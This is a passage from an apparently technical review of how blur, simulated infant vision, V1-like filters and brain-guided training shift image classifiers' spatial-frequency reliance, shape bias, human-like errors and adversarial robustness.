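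The stronger evidence comes from a network that Li and colleagues trained from scratch behind a fixed Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation *σ* of 1.5 pixels. Such a blur multiplies the contrast at each frequency *f*, in cycles per pixel, by

*B*(*f*) = e^(−2π²*σ*²*f*²).

At 8 cycles per image, or a quarter of a cycle per pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, the blur lets through only 6 per cent of the contrast, so an attacker needs a perturbation 16 times as strong to change the network's input by the same amount. At 3 cycles per image, it lets through 68 per cent. The blur therefore forces the attacker towards lower frequencies, where photographs differ most and a network's decisions may be harder to change.

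Li and colleagues took the blur into account when calculating their attacks. They report that blurring made the network about as robust as more elaborate methods did, while the network still classified about 90 per cent of clean pictures correctly. On pictures with corruptions such as snow, fog and random noise, accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength of blur, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The low-frequency explanation worked less well for ImageNet, where two adversarially trained networks relied on lower frequencies than an ordinary one but did worse on corrupted pictures.

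The animal results give no reason to think that the human band is best for robustness. Li and colleagues estimated that V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image in mice and 16.3 in monkeys, at the image sizes the animals saw. The monkey figure is close to the revised human centre of 19, yet the mouse training gave the larger gain in robustness. Differences in network, pictures and training method could also explain this. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that the preferred frequencies of robust networks are more like those of monkey V1 than the preferred frequencies of non-robust networks are, so a monkey-like preference can also accompany robustness.

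### Blurring only the test pictures

Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network learned to classify blurred pictures. Wolff and colleagues used networks that others had already trained and blurred only the test pictures, to see whether this would make the networks' answers more like people's. They used the pictures and human answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected. Their main network was a large version of OpenCLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the category name that best matches it.

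They measured agreement with people by error consistency, the degree to which two observers get the same pictures right and the same pictures wrong, beyond what chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

*p*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

If the actual share is *p*, error consistency is

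*κ* = (*p* − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

*κ* is 1 when the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. Two different wrong answers count as agreement, as when a person calls a dog a cat and a network calls it a truck. Wolff and colleagues calculated *κ* separately for each person and each condition, then averaged the results.

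| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

A blur of 2.5 pixels closed more than half of the gap in error consistency between the network and people. Shape bias rose steadily as the blur increased, while error consistency peaked and then fell. Almost all the other networks also improved on both measures. For example, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with a blur of 3 pixels and no extra training.

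The blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 6 points, to the human level. Matching human accuracy probably accounts for some of the gain in *κ*, because *κ* can't reach its maximum when one observer makes more errors than the other. But losing accuracy isn't enough by itself to raise *κ*. If the average accuracies applied to a single set of 1,000 pictures, the network and a person would agree on 623 by chance, and a *κ* of 0.28 means that they agree on 729. If the network then lost 6 points of accuracy on randomly chosen pictures, *κ* would fall to 0.24. With the blur it rose to 0.37, so the network's errors must have shifted towards the pictures that people also get wrong.

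Better recognition and more human-like errors eventually conflict. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a network can reach an error consistency of at most 0.67 on these pictures, at an accuracy of 67 per cent. This is above the human average of 0.43 because a network can follow the pattern the participants share, whereas each person also makes individual errors. As a network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its error consistency approaches 0.

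### Imagen, a learned filter and the human eye

These results offer a simpler explanation for the scores of Imagen, a text-to-image model that researchers have also used as a classifier. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes any detail finer than 32 cycles per image along either axis. It had the highest error consistency before Wolff and colleagues' experiment, and Priyank Jaini and colleagues suggested that generative training, or the noise in that training, might explain its preference for low frequencies.

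When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's pictures to the same size as Imagen's and enlarged them again, OpenCLIP overtook Imagen on error consistency and closed about four fifths of the gap in shape bias. Shrinking the pictures is therefore enough to produce most of Imagen's human-like behaviour in a network without generative training. The researchers did not test Imagen on full-size pictures, so its generative training may still contribute something, particularly to shape bias.

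The researchers also looked for a better filter than a Gaussian blur. For each picture, they worked out whether a right or a wrong answer would better match the participants' answers. Leaving the network's weights unchanged, a program then adjusted how much of each frequency the filter kept until the network tended to give the better-matching answers. The result was again a low-pass filter, and it raised error consistency only to 0.38. This gain may be exaggerated, because the program set 12,544 values using fewer than 12,000 pictures, and the researchers tested the filter on the same pictures. They also penalised large values to prevent overfitting, and this penalty favours removing any frequency that contributes little.

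Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it imitates the limits of human vision. They used a standard formula for human contrast sensitivity, based on gratings that flicker or move, to calculate the sensitivity curve for a display lasting 200 milliseconds. The Gaussian blur that fitted this curve best had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest error consistency. Filtering the pictures with the curve itself gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur.

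The match is impressive, but it relies on a calculated curve rather than measurements of the people who classified the pictures. The fit also weighted low frequencies much more heavily, where photographs have most of their energy, although changing the exact weighting made little difference.

### Shape bias, human-like errors and attacks

Wolff and colleagues did not attack any of their networks, so their results are not direct evidence about adversarial robustness. A gain in shape bias or error consistency is a poor substitute for such a test, because a network can improve on one of the three measures without improving on the others. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training gave ResNet-50s more shape bias but made them worse at recognising pictures with random alterations. On sketches, adversarially trained networks made errors more like those of other networks than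 those of people. A Noisy Student network was more accurate than people across the 17 sets but had poor error consistency with them.

Blurring the test pictures without retraining the network could make it harder or easier to fool. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it can't enlarge a perturbation. Fooling the network through the blur takes at least as large a perturbation as fooling it directly on an already blurred picture. But a network trained on sharp pictures may be less certain about a blurred one, so a smaller perturbation might change its answer. Only an attack on the blur and network together would show which effect is larger. Li and colleagues' success doesn't settle this, because their networks had adapted to the blur during training.

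### From a low-pass filter to a narrow channel

The human channel excludes both coarse structure and fine detail. Blurring removes only fine detail, so its success supports only part of the proposal to give networks that channel. By the 2023 measurements, that is the smaller part, because most of the networks' extra width was at the coarse end.

The best blur also fits the revised estimate of the human channel's centre, 19 cycles per image, much better than the 39.6 reported in 2023. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a blur of 2.5 pixels halves the contrast at 17 cycles per image. It leaves 41 per cent of the contrast at 19 cycles and only 2 per cent at 39.6. If the older figure were right, the blur that makes OpenCLIP's errors most human-like would almost erase the frequencies people rely on most. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers in 2023 had unlimited time and saw the pictures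 at unknown sizes.

The little evidence on removing coarse structure is discouraging. Wolff and colleagues tried high-pass filters with cutoffs from 10 to 158 cycles per image and found large drops in accuracy and low error consistency. Those filters kept all the detail above the cutoff, so they did not test a band limited on both sides. The learned filter could have removed the lowest frequencies but did not. However, the researchers smoothed it across neighbouring frequencies, which would have partly filled any narrow gap there.

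Blurring may also make a network more human-like without any narrow filter. Chung, Legge and Tjan's ideal observer for letters had only the eye's broad contrast sensitivity, yet its performance showed a narrow channel. Wolff and colleagues found that a broad filter resembling the eye's sensitivity was enough to make OpenCLIP's errors more human-like, which fits this explanation at least as well as one based on a dedicated narrow filter. They did not measure the blurred network's channel with noise, which would have shown whether the channel had become narrower.

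The best filter may also depend on viewing time. When people look for longer, their contrast sensitivity peaks at about 3 cycles per degree and falls on both sides, so a filter that imitates it would weaken the coarsest structure as well as fine detail. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer displays because people would make too few errors to compare and would move their eyes around the picture. At any viewing time, the most direct test would be to run one network with a low-pass filter and then a band-pass filter with the same upper cutoff, measuring shape bias, error consistency and white-box accuracy with each. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wolff and colleagues did this.

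## Training networks on images limited as human vision is in childhood

Blurring test images affects a network only after it has been trained, whereas infants have poor vision while they are still learning to see. A newborn's acuity is worse than 20/600, so the baby would have to be closer than 20 feet to make out a pattern that an adult with normal sight can make out at 600 feet. Newborns also miss faint contrasts and most colour. Several groups have limited training images in similar ways and then tested the networks on ordinary images, to find out whether limited early input changes what a network relies on.

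### Blurred pictures first, or throughout

Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that infants benefit from blurred vision because it makes them combine information across large areas. Children treated for cataracts present at birth later have trouble judging how the parts of a face fit together. The paper suggested that this is because their acuity is too high when they begin to see after treatment, rather than because they missed a critical period for learning faces, which is the usual explanation. Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on faces and found that starting with blurred pictures gave it filters that covered larger areas and helped it recognise faces across a range of resolutions.

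Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures. This network did better than the blur-first network at every level of blur. They then trained one network for 250 epochs (passes through the training pictures) on blurred faces followed by 500 on the mixture, and another for 500 epochs on the mixture alone. The second did better despite having less training. The benefit in the original experiment therefore probably came from training on both kinds of picture, not from training on the blurred ones first. However, *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that a network learned everyday categories more accurately when its pictures started out blurred and gradually sharpened.

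Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional architectures on greyscale ImageNet pictures, mixing blurred and sharp ones throughout. In the strong version, the blur had a standard deviation of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, each equally often. In the weak version, 69 per cent of the pictures stayed sharp and most of the others had a blur of 1 pixel, roughly the defocus people experience when they look from one thing to the next. Shao and colleagues later used these blur widths and proportions in one of their training conditions.

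Strong blur raised shape bias to more than 0.6. Jang and Tong also measured how individual units responded to gratings. Blur training shifted the units' tuning to lower frequencies and, in most networks, broadened it, especially in the middle layers. A unit's tuning is not the same as the whole network's channel, but this result gives no evidence that blur training narrows either.

The gain in adversarial robustness was small. Under projected gradient descent with an L-infinity limit of 0.001, average accuracy rose from 13.6 to 19.6 per cent. With an L2 limit of 1, it rose from 4.5 to 12.0 per cent.

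Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. They trained a network on strongly blurred CIFAR-10 pictures and then on sharper ones, but kept including blurred pictures so that the network would not forget them. In the last 160 of 200 epochs, 80 per cent of the pictures were sharp. Errors on corrupted pictures fell from 24.6 per cent to 17.6, while errors on clean ones rose from 5.4 to 6.6. The success rate of an attack limited to 2/255 fell only from 54 per cent to 50, and adding the blur schedule to adversarial training did not lower that rate.

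The order of training again mattered little. When Raj and colleagues blurred 20 per cent of the pictures throughout training, errors on corrupted pictures fell to 18.0 per cent, nearly as far as with the full schedule. A reversed schedule gave 36 per cent errors, but it also blurred far more of the pictures, so it does not isolate the effect of order.

### From birth to age 25

Blur imitates only one of an infant's limits. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, added contrast and colour. They collected published measurements of all three abilities from birth to age 25, fitted a smooth curve to each, and used the curves to degrade the training pictures. One setting, *α*, fixes how many months of human development each epoch represents. At a simulated age of *t* months, a program applies three limits:

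- **Acuity.** The program blurs the picture with a standard deviation of 4 × (20/600) × *w*/(100*x*) pixels, where *w* is the picture's width and *x* the acuity as a fraction. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 at 20/20.
- **Contrast.** The program splits the picture into its spatial-frequency components and deletes those whose power is below a threshold.
- **Colour.** The program blends the picture with a grey copy, using less grey as the simulated age rises.

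The contrast threshold is

*T* = *βP*(1 − *C*)/max(*t*/*λ*, 1),

where *P* is the power of the picture's strongest component and *C* is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The setting *β* fixes the threshold at birth. The setting *λ*, in months, determines when the threshold starts to fall faster than *C* alone would make it.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of these settings on a small set of 280,000 pictures and chose three. They named the variants DVD, for "developmental visual diet". DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape bias and DVD-B balances the two. They then trained a ResNet-50 with each variant on ecoset, which has 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories.

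| Training | Months per epoch (*α*) | *β* | *λ* (months) | Shape bias, small set | Shape bias, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On ecoset, the ordinary network classified 63.0 per cent of pictures correctly. DVD-P did slightly better, at 65.0 per cent, while DVD-B scored 4.3 points lower than the ordinary network. The pace of the simulated childhood may explain much of this. DVD-S took all 300 epochs of training to reach age 25, while DVD-P would have reached it after 75, leaving 225 epochs for pictures of adult quality.

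The researchers chose the settings partly by shape bias, so a high score on the same kind of test is not surprising. But the gain also appeared on ImageNet and in eight other architectures without further tuning. A separate test hid the outlines of objects in scenes such as forests and cities. DVD-S identified the hidden shape in 36 per cent of these pictures, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures identified only 14 per cent, despite its high shape bias. DVD-S therefore seems to have learned something about shape that the standard shape-bias score doesn't measure.

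### Contrast did more than blur

Lu and colleagues trained a network with every combination of the three limits to find out which mattered most. Shape bias was 0.34 for the ordinary network, 0.41 with the acuity limit alone, 0.44 with acuity and colour together, 0.73 with contrast alone, and 0.85 with all three. Contrast alone therefore produced about three quarters of the full gain, and acuity alone about a seventh. The gain from acuity is doubtful, because each figure comes from a single training run and the ordinary network's average shape bias during training is given elsewhere in the paper as about 0.43.

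These results only weakly support the idea that a frequency channel explains shape bias. If networks prefer texture because they rely on frequencies that are too high, blurring away those frequencies should have helped much more. Lu and colleagues argue that a component's strength matters as well as its frequency. They say strong coarse components carry an object's overall structure, while weak components carry little more than texture, even at low frequencies.

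The experiment doesn't separate contrast from frequency cleanly, though, because the fine components of a photograph are usually the weak ones. Suppose power falls as 1/*f*², and the strongest component is the picture's average brightness, with 100 times the power of a typical component at 1 cycle per image. At birth, when *β* is 0.0001, the threshold is then one hundredth of the power at 1 cycle per image. Typical components fall below it beyond 10 cycles per image, and only unusually strong ones remain. The contrast limit would then act much like a low-pass filter, except that it would keep the sharpest edges.

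Lu and colleagues got similar results when they multiplied the components by a contrast sensitivity function instead of deleting the weak ones. If the multiplier varied with frequency, as contrast sensitivity normally does, this version was also a frequency filter.

The two limits also last for different lengths of time. Infants reach nearly adult acuity within a few years, according to *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, and at two months per epoch, three years pass in 18 epochs. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly, so its limit affects more of the training. The difference matters because networks can lose what they learned early in training. Jang and Tong had found that a network trained on gradually sharper pictures soon lost its ability to recognise blurred ones. When they kept strong blur throughout training, blur alone raised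 shape bias above 0.6. The ordinary network in Lu and colleagues' comparison had also seen some blurred pictures, because blur was one of the random alterations used in training all the networks.

A short period of infant-like blur adds little shape bias, but a longer one might add much more. A fairer comparison would apply a plain low-pass filter for the same number of epochs as the contrast limit, with the filter removing as much power at each frequency as the limit does.

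Order seems to matter more here than in the experiments with blur alone. Lu and colleagues also trained a network with the same limits on acuity, contrast and colour, but in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a markedly higher shape bias, averaged over three training runs. Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the shuffled network still received severely limited images late in training and had less time to forget what it learned from them.

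*Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes* (2025) describes a related training method for networks that learn from unlabelled videos. Over the course of training, the videos change from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and their frames stay in their natural order.

### Resistance to very small attacks

Lu and colleagues attacked DVD-B and the ordinary network with three white-box methods: projected gradient descent, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the fast gradient method (FGM). FGSM and FGM change the image in a single step, while projected gradient descent takes several. The table gives accuracy at the largest perturbation tested.

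| Attack | Limit | Ordinary network (%) | DVD-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.001 | 17 | 40 |
| FGM | 0.3 | 13 | 32 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.001 | 11 | 39 |

The gains are large. The test images were not filtered, so the resistance comes from what the network learned. By contrast, the input to Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was blurred first, which weakened the perturbation itself.

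But the perturbations were tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store. It is half the limit in Gavrikov and Keuper's weak attack and a hundredth of the limit in the 2023 experiment on 76 networks. The results therefore don't show how well DVD-B would resist the larger perturbations that adversarial training usually targets.

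Lu and colleagues compared DVD-B with networks adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. Those networks did well against the white-box attacks, but DVD-B did better in noise and on most naturally degraded pictures, and took less than a quarter of the computing time. Lu and colleagues count the noise as a "black-box attack", although it was random and not aimed at any network. Of the three childhood limits on vision, the limit on contrast again gave the most protection on its own, against both attacks and noise.

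### A channel that nobody measured

Neither Jang and Tong nor Lu and colleagues measured their networks' channels with noise in one frequency band at a time, so it is unknown whether either kind of training brings a network closer to the human channel. There is no obvious reason why either kind would narrow the channel by raising its lower frequency limit, because both leave the strong coarse structure in the images.

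Jang and Tong have published their trained networks, so anyone could run the masking test on them. The tester would need to use the later rule for measuring channel width, because both kinds of training made networks more tolerant of random noise, and greater tolerance alone can make a channel look narrower under the 2023 rule.

### Human-like filters in the first layer

Researchers can also build human-like limits into the network itself, as Joel Dapello and colleagues did in 2020 with VOneNet, whose first stage is modelled on V1. According to *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022), Dapello and colleagues had found that networks whose responses better match those of V1 neurons also tend to resist attacks better.

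VOneNet's first stage is a bank of Gabor filters, each responding to a small patch of grating at one frequency and orientation. A non-linear step follows, then random variation that imitates the irregular firing of neurons. The filters stay fixed while the rest of the network learns. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports that the parts of this stage seem to jointly produce the network's robustness, and that different parts matter for different attacks and corruptions.

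VOneResNet-50's channel has been measured, unlike those of the networks trained on images that simulate childhood vision. It is no narrower than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Subramanian and colleagues' 2023 table lists widths of 4.2 octaves for VOneResNet-50 and 4.0 for ResNet-50, a difference smaller than the fitting error of about half an octave. VOneResNet-50's channel is centred at a lower frequency, 27 cycles per image instead of 39, and the network is more sensitive to noise at that centre, with a peak sensitivity of 1.22 against 0.71.

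A wide channel is unsurprising in this design. Each Gabor filter passes a narrow band, but together the filters cover many bands, and the later layers can use all of them. V1 itself has neurons tuned to many frequencies, so copying its filters does not copy whatever makes people rely on only some of those frequencies.

Later work has kept the fixed first stage and refined it. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes that the gain in robustness depends on how well the filters match real V1 neurons. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds another fixed stage, which simulates the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex. This stage makes networks more robust to common corruptions, and its benefit adds to that of the V1 stage.

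In *Spatial Frequency Decoupling*, Arslan, Fux and colleagues (2024) designed networks that process coarse structure before fine detail. They had first recorded electrical brain activity from ten people, and could identify a picture earlier from the response to its low frequencies than from the response to its high ones. The networks were more robust to changes of viewpoint and to turbulence, although they still used both low and high frequencies.

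## Training networks to use the human channel

In 2026, Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely more on the human channel, the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image. When attacked, these networks were less robust than ordinary ones. Blurred pictures, simulated childhood vision and V1-like filters change what reaches a network, but they don't single out this channel.

The experiment was part of an attempt to explain why networks trained to imitate the human brain resist adversarial attacks better than others. If that training works by moving a network towards the frequencies people use, moving it by another method should bring the same benefit.

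### Neural guidance

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained networks to imitate the brain using a method they call neural guidance. Each network learns to classify pictures while also learning to predict how one area of a person's brain responds to them. The responses came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public set of fMRI scans of people viewing photographs. The main results use one participant's scans.

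Nobody can view enough pictures in a scanner to train a network, so the researchers first built a stand-in for each brain area. They took 8,859 photographs with the area's response to each, and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to predict the response from the photograph. These predictors then guided new ResNet-18s, which sorted pictures into 50 ImageNet categories. Each new network had one output for the category and another for the brain response. For a picture *x* with label *y*, training minimised the average of

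*ℓ*(*c*(*x*), *y*) + *α*‖*h*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖².

The first term is the classification error of the category output *c*. The second is the squared distance between the network's brain output *h* and the predictor's output *g*, weighted by *α*. The network computes *c* and *h* from the same features, so the second term pushes it towards features that also predict the brain's response.

The researchers guided seven networks, each with a different brain area in or near the ventral stream, and trained four controls. One control had no guidance and one followed an untrained predictor. The other two followed the trained predictors for V1 and for TO, a region on the side of the brain that responds to motion and three-dimensional shape, but the predictor and the network received different pictures.

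All four controls were about equally easy to fool. Guidance from V1 or V2 made a network somewhat more robust, V4 helped more, three later areas helped more still, and TO helped most. The order was the same with other kinds of attack and similar with the scans of three other participants. But TO also had the cleanest signal and the most accurate predictor, so its larger effect may partly reflect better data.

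### Reading reliance from an attack

Like Li and colleagues, Shao and colleagues examined adversarial perturbations to find out which frequencies each network relied on. An attack that can make only small changes to an image should concentrate them at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Shao's team attacked every network with projected gradient descent at a limit of 4/255, kept the perturbations that turned a right answer into a wrong one (about 1,900 per network), and calculated what share of the perturbations' power fell in each octave.

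A simple case shows why this should work. If a network multiplies each frequency component of the picture by a weight *w* and adds up the results, the most damaging perturbation of a given L2 size is proportional to the weights. The share of the perturbation's power at each component is therefore *w*² divided by the sum of *w*² over all components.

In critical-band masking, random noise of fixed strength, spread over an octave, disturbs this simple network in proportion to the average *w*² in that octave, whereas the perturbation's power there is the sum. Each octave has four times as many components as the one below it, so if a network were equally sensitive to noise in every octave, its perturbations would have about three quarters of their power in the top octave. The perturbations' power also rose towards high frequencies in Shao and colleagues' networks, but this alone doesn't show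 that a network depends mostly on fine detail.

Being sensitive to a frequency also differs from needing it. Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, compared the two for pictures from CIFAR-10. For each picture, they trained a map of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each frequency component, to keep as little of the picture as possible while the network still classified it correctly. They trained a second map on the adversarially attacked version to keep only what the network's wrong answer depended on. The cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 when they keep the same components in the same proportions and 0 when they share none, averaged 0.49 with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Attacks tend to use the frequencies a network needs, but the match can be poor for any one picture.

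### What guidance changed

Shao and colleagues compared the perturbation spectra of ten networks, seven guided and three controls, with that of the unguided network, then correlated the change in each band with the gain in robustness. Robustness rose with the share of power between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98) and below 3.5 (0.87). It fell as the share between 7 and 14 (−0.67) or between 56 and 112 (−0.81) increased. They describe no pattern in the two remaining octaves, 3.5 to 7 and 14 to 28.

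Among ten networks, a correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings are the same except for two swaps between neighbours. This near-perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guided networks form a series, from those that guidance changed little to those it changed a lot. Any property that shifts steadily along the series will correlate strongly with robustness, whether or not it contributes to it.

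The bands aren't independent either, because the shares must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose attacks on the unguided network put 50 per cent of their power into the top octave and 25 per cent into the one below. If guidance cuts the top octave's share to 44 per cent and the other bands grow in proportion, the octave below rises to 28 per cent, although the network has become no more sensitive there. This effect can't explain all the results, because the share between 7 and 14 cycles per image didn't rise in the same way. But the correlation for that band is the weakest of the four, and its 3.3 per cent probability of arising by chance would not pass a test that allowed for six bands.

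### Scrambling everything outside a band

To test for a causal effect, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without any brain data and altered some of the training pictures. They left one frequency band of each altered picture intact and made the others useless for recognition by scrambling their phase. A grating's phase is the position of its light bars. Outlines appear where gratings of many frequencies line up, so shifting each grating sideways by a random amount destroys the outlines without changing the grating's contrast.

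The procedure for one picture had four steps:

1. Split the picture into gratings and record the contrast and phase *φ* of each.
2. Draw a random phase *ψ* for each grating.
3. Set the new phase to the angle of *M*e^(i*φ*) + (1 − *M*)e^(i*ψ*), where the mask *M* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the grating's frequency.
4. Rebuild the picture from the new phases and the old contrasts.

The phase is unchanged where *M* is 1 and random where *M* is 0. For values in between, the new phase stays within a limited range of the original, such as 20 degrees when *M* is 0.75 and 90 degrees when *M* is 0.5.

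Of the four main conditions, one kept the human channel and another kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, the range that had correlated with robustness. The other two used the frequency curves of Gaussian blurs from Li and colleagues and from Jang and Tong, but only as masks, so no picture was blurry. Shao and colleagues later added a fifth condition, which gave each altered picture either the human-channel mask or the low-frequency mask.

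Every condition had a weak and a strong version, and the strong one had more scrambled pictures. The researchers trained five ResNet-18s for each version, from different random starting weights. They attacked each network on 2,500 unscrambled pictures at seven limits from 1/255 to 7/255, and scored robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against the limit.

| Condition | Frequencies left intact (cycles per image) | Training pictures scrambled, weak and strong | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
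|---|---|---|---|
| Human channel | 28–56 | 30%, 50% | lower, and lowest with the strong version |
| Very low frequencies | below 3.5 | 30%, 50% | similar or slightly higher |
| One blur curve | low ones, fading to half at 28 | 30%, 50% | similar or slightly higher |
| Mixed blur curves | low ones, fading to half at between 5 and 42 | 31%, 80% | similar or slightly higher |
| Combined | below 3.5 in some pictures, 28–56 in others | 30%, 50% | lower |

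The first condition ranked below ordinary training in robustness. If the human channel were the source of robustness, that condition should have ranked highest, followed by the two blur conditions, which keep part of that channel. Adding low frequencies in the combined condition did not fix this. However, no single altered picture in that condition kept both bands, so the networks never had to combine them to recognise a scrambled picture.

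Part of the loss may come from how robustness was scored. The score counts correct answers under attack, so it also depends on a network's accuracy on clean pictures. The 2024 paper divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, but the 2026 score is not adjusted this way. Scrambling half of the training pictures could plausibly have lowered clean accuracy, and the score with it. This is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because at least as many pictures were scrambled in the low-frequency conditions and robustness did not fall.

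Low frequencies gave only a small benefit. To compare it with the benefit of brain data, Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks from pretrained weights, using the same recipe as for the guided networks. The pretrained weights were hard to change, and the researchers had to scramble 80 per cent of the pictures in the condition that kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. That network's reliance on low frequencies then shifted about twice as far as the guided networks' did, but it was no more robust than any of them. The mixed-blur network shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network guided by LO, one of the later visual areas. A shift towards low frequencies is evidently not enough to produce the benefit of neural guidance.

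The blur conditions do not exactly reproduce the earlier experiments. Li and colleagues used a blur of 1.5 pixels on pictures 32 pixels wide, which halves the contrast at 4 cycles per image. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the same blur halves the contrast at 28 cycles per image, so the mask in this condition kept much more detail relative to the picture. A blur of 10.5 pixels would have matched the one Li and colleagues used.

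### Scrambling only the human band, and filtering instead

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the human channel is necessary for robustness, even if extra reliance on it does harm. They inverted the mask, scrambling the human band and leaving everything else intact. Robustness fell, but it fell further when they instead scrambled the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. They concluded that the human channel is at most weakly necessary.

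That comparison favours the conclusion somewhat, because the low range covers nearly two octaves and the human band covers only one. Oddly, robustness also fell both when the human band was the only one left intact and when it was the only one scrambled. Scrambling any band might do some harm. Training networks with a different single octave scrambled, such as 7 to 14 or 56 to 112 cycles per image, would show how much of the loss is specific to the human band.

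Ordinary filtering, which removes the unwanted frequencies, shifted the networks' reliance much less precisely than scrambling did. The human-channel filter produced only a small shift, and the filter for the lowest frequencies raised reliance mostly in octaves above its target. No filtered condition improved robustness. Shao and colleagues suggest that a network can keep relying on a band that is missing from some pictures because the band is still useful in the others. In a scrambled picture, the band is present at full contrast but misleading, so relying on it causes errors.

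In *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, a conference abstract from the same project, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) report no gain in any condition, either with filtering or with noise used to suppress particular bands. The small low-frequency gain in the full paper may therefore depend on the training method, but the human band failed in both reports.

### Which human channel the networks learned

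Shao and colleagues used the 2023 experiment's estimate of the human channel, 28 to 56 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues have since revised that estimate to roughly 11 to 32 cycles per image, a 1.5-octave band centred on about 19. The two bands overlap only from 28 to 32, which is 13 per cent of the revised channel in octaves.

If the revised figure is right, the correlation of 0.98 is for a band that lies mostly above the human channel. Two thirds of the revised channel falls in the octave from 14 to 28, for which Shao and colleagues describe no pattern. Another fifth falls between 11 and 14, within the octave that less robust networks relied on more. The claim that neural guidance moves networks towards the human channel would then lose most of its support.

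The revised channel would also change the interpretation of the training experiment. Pictures with intact phase only from 28 to 56 cycles per image would have taught the networks to use finer detail than people do and to discount most of the frequencies people rely on, so a loss of robustness would not be surprising. The condition with one blur curve comes closer to testing the revised channel, because its mask is 0.90 at 11 cycles per image and 0.73 at 19. Those networks were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so, but their mask also kept all the coarser structure, so the result can't be attributed to the channel.

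There is a complication in the formula for the human-channel mask. As printed, it is

*M*(*f*) = e^(−(log₂ *f* − 4.5)²/(2 × 0.4246²)),

with *f* in cycles per image. The numbers come from the 2023 fit, which counted octaves up from 1.75 cycles per image and so put the centre at 39.6. The printed formula leaves out the 1.75, and its peak is at 2^4.5, or 22.6. The table shows how much of the original phase each version would keep.

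| Frequency (cycles per image) | Mask centred on 39.6 | Mask as printed, centred on 22.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 19 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 28 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

If the program followed the printed formula, the networks learned a band from 16 to 32 cycles per image. That band is almost entirely inside the revised human channel, so the negative result would apply to that channel after all. More probably, the error is only in the text, because Shao and colleagues report that reliance rose in their target band, which they mark on their plots as 28 to 56. Their code is public, and plotting the mask would show which band they used.

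### More reliance, but perhaps no narrower

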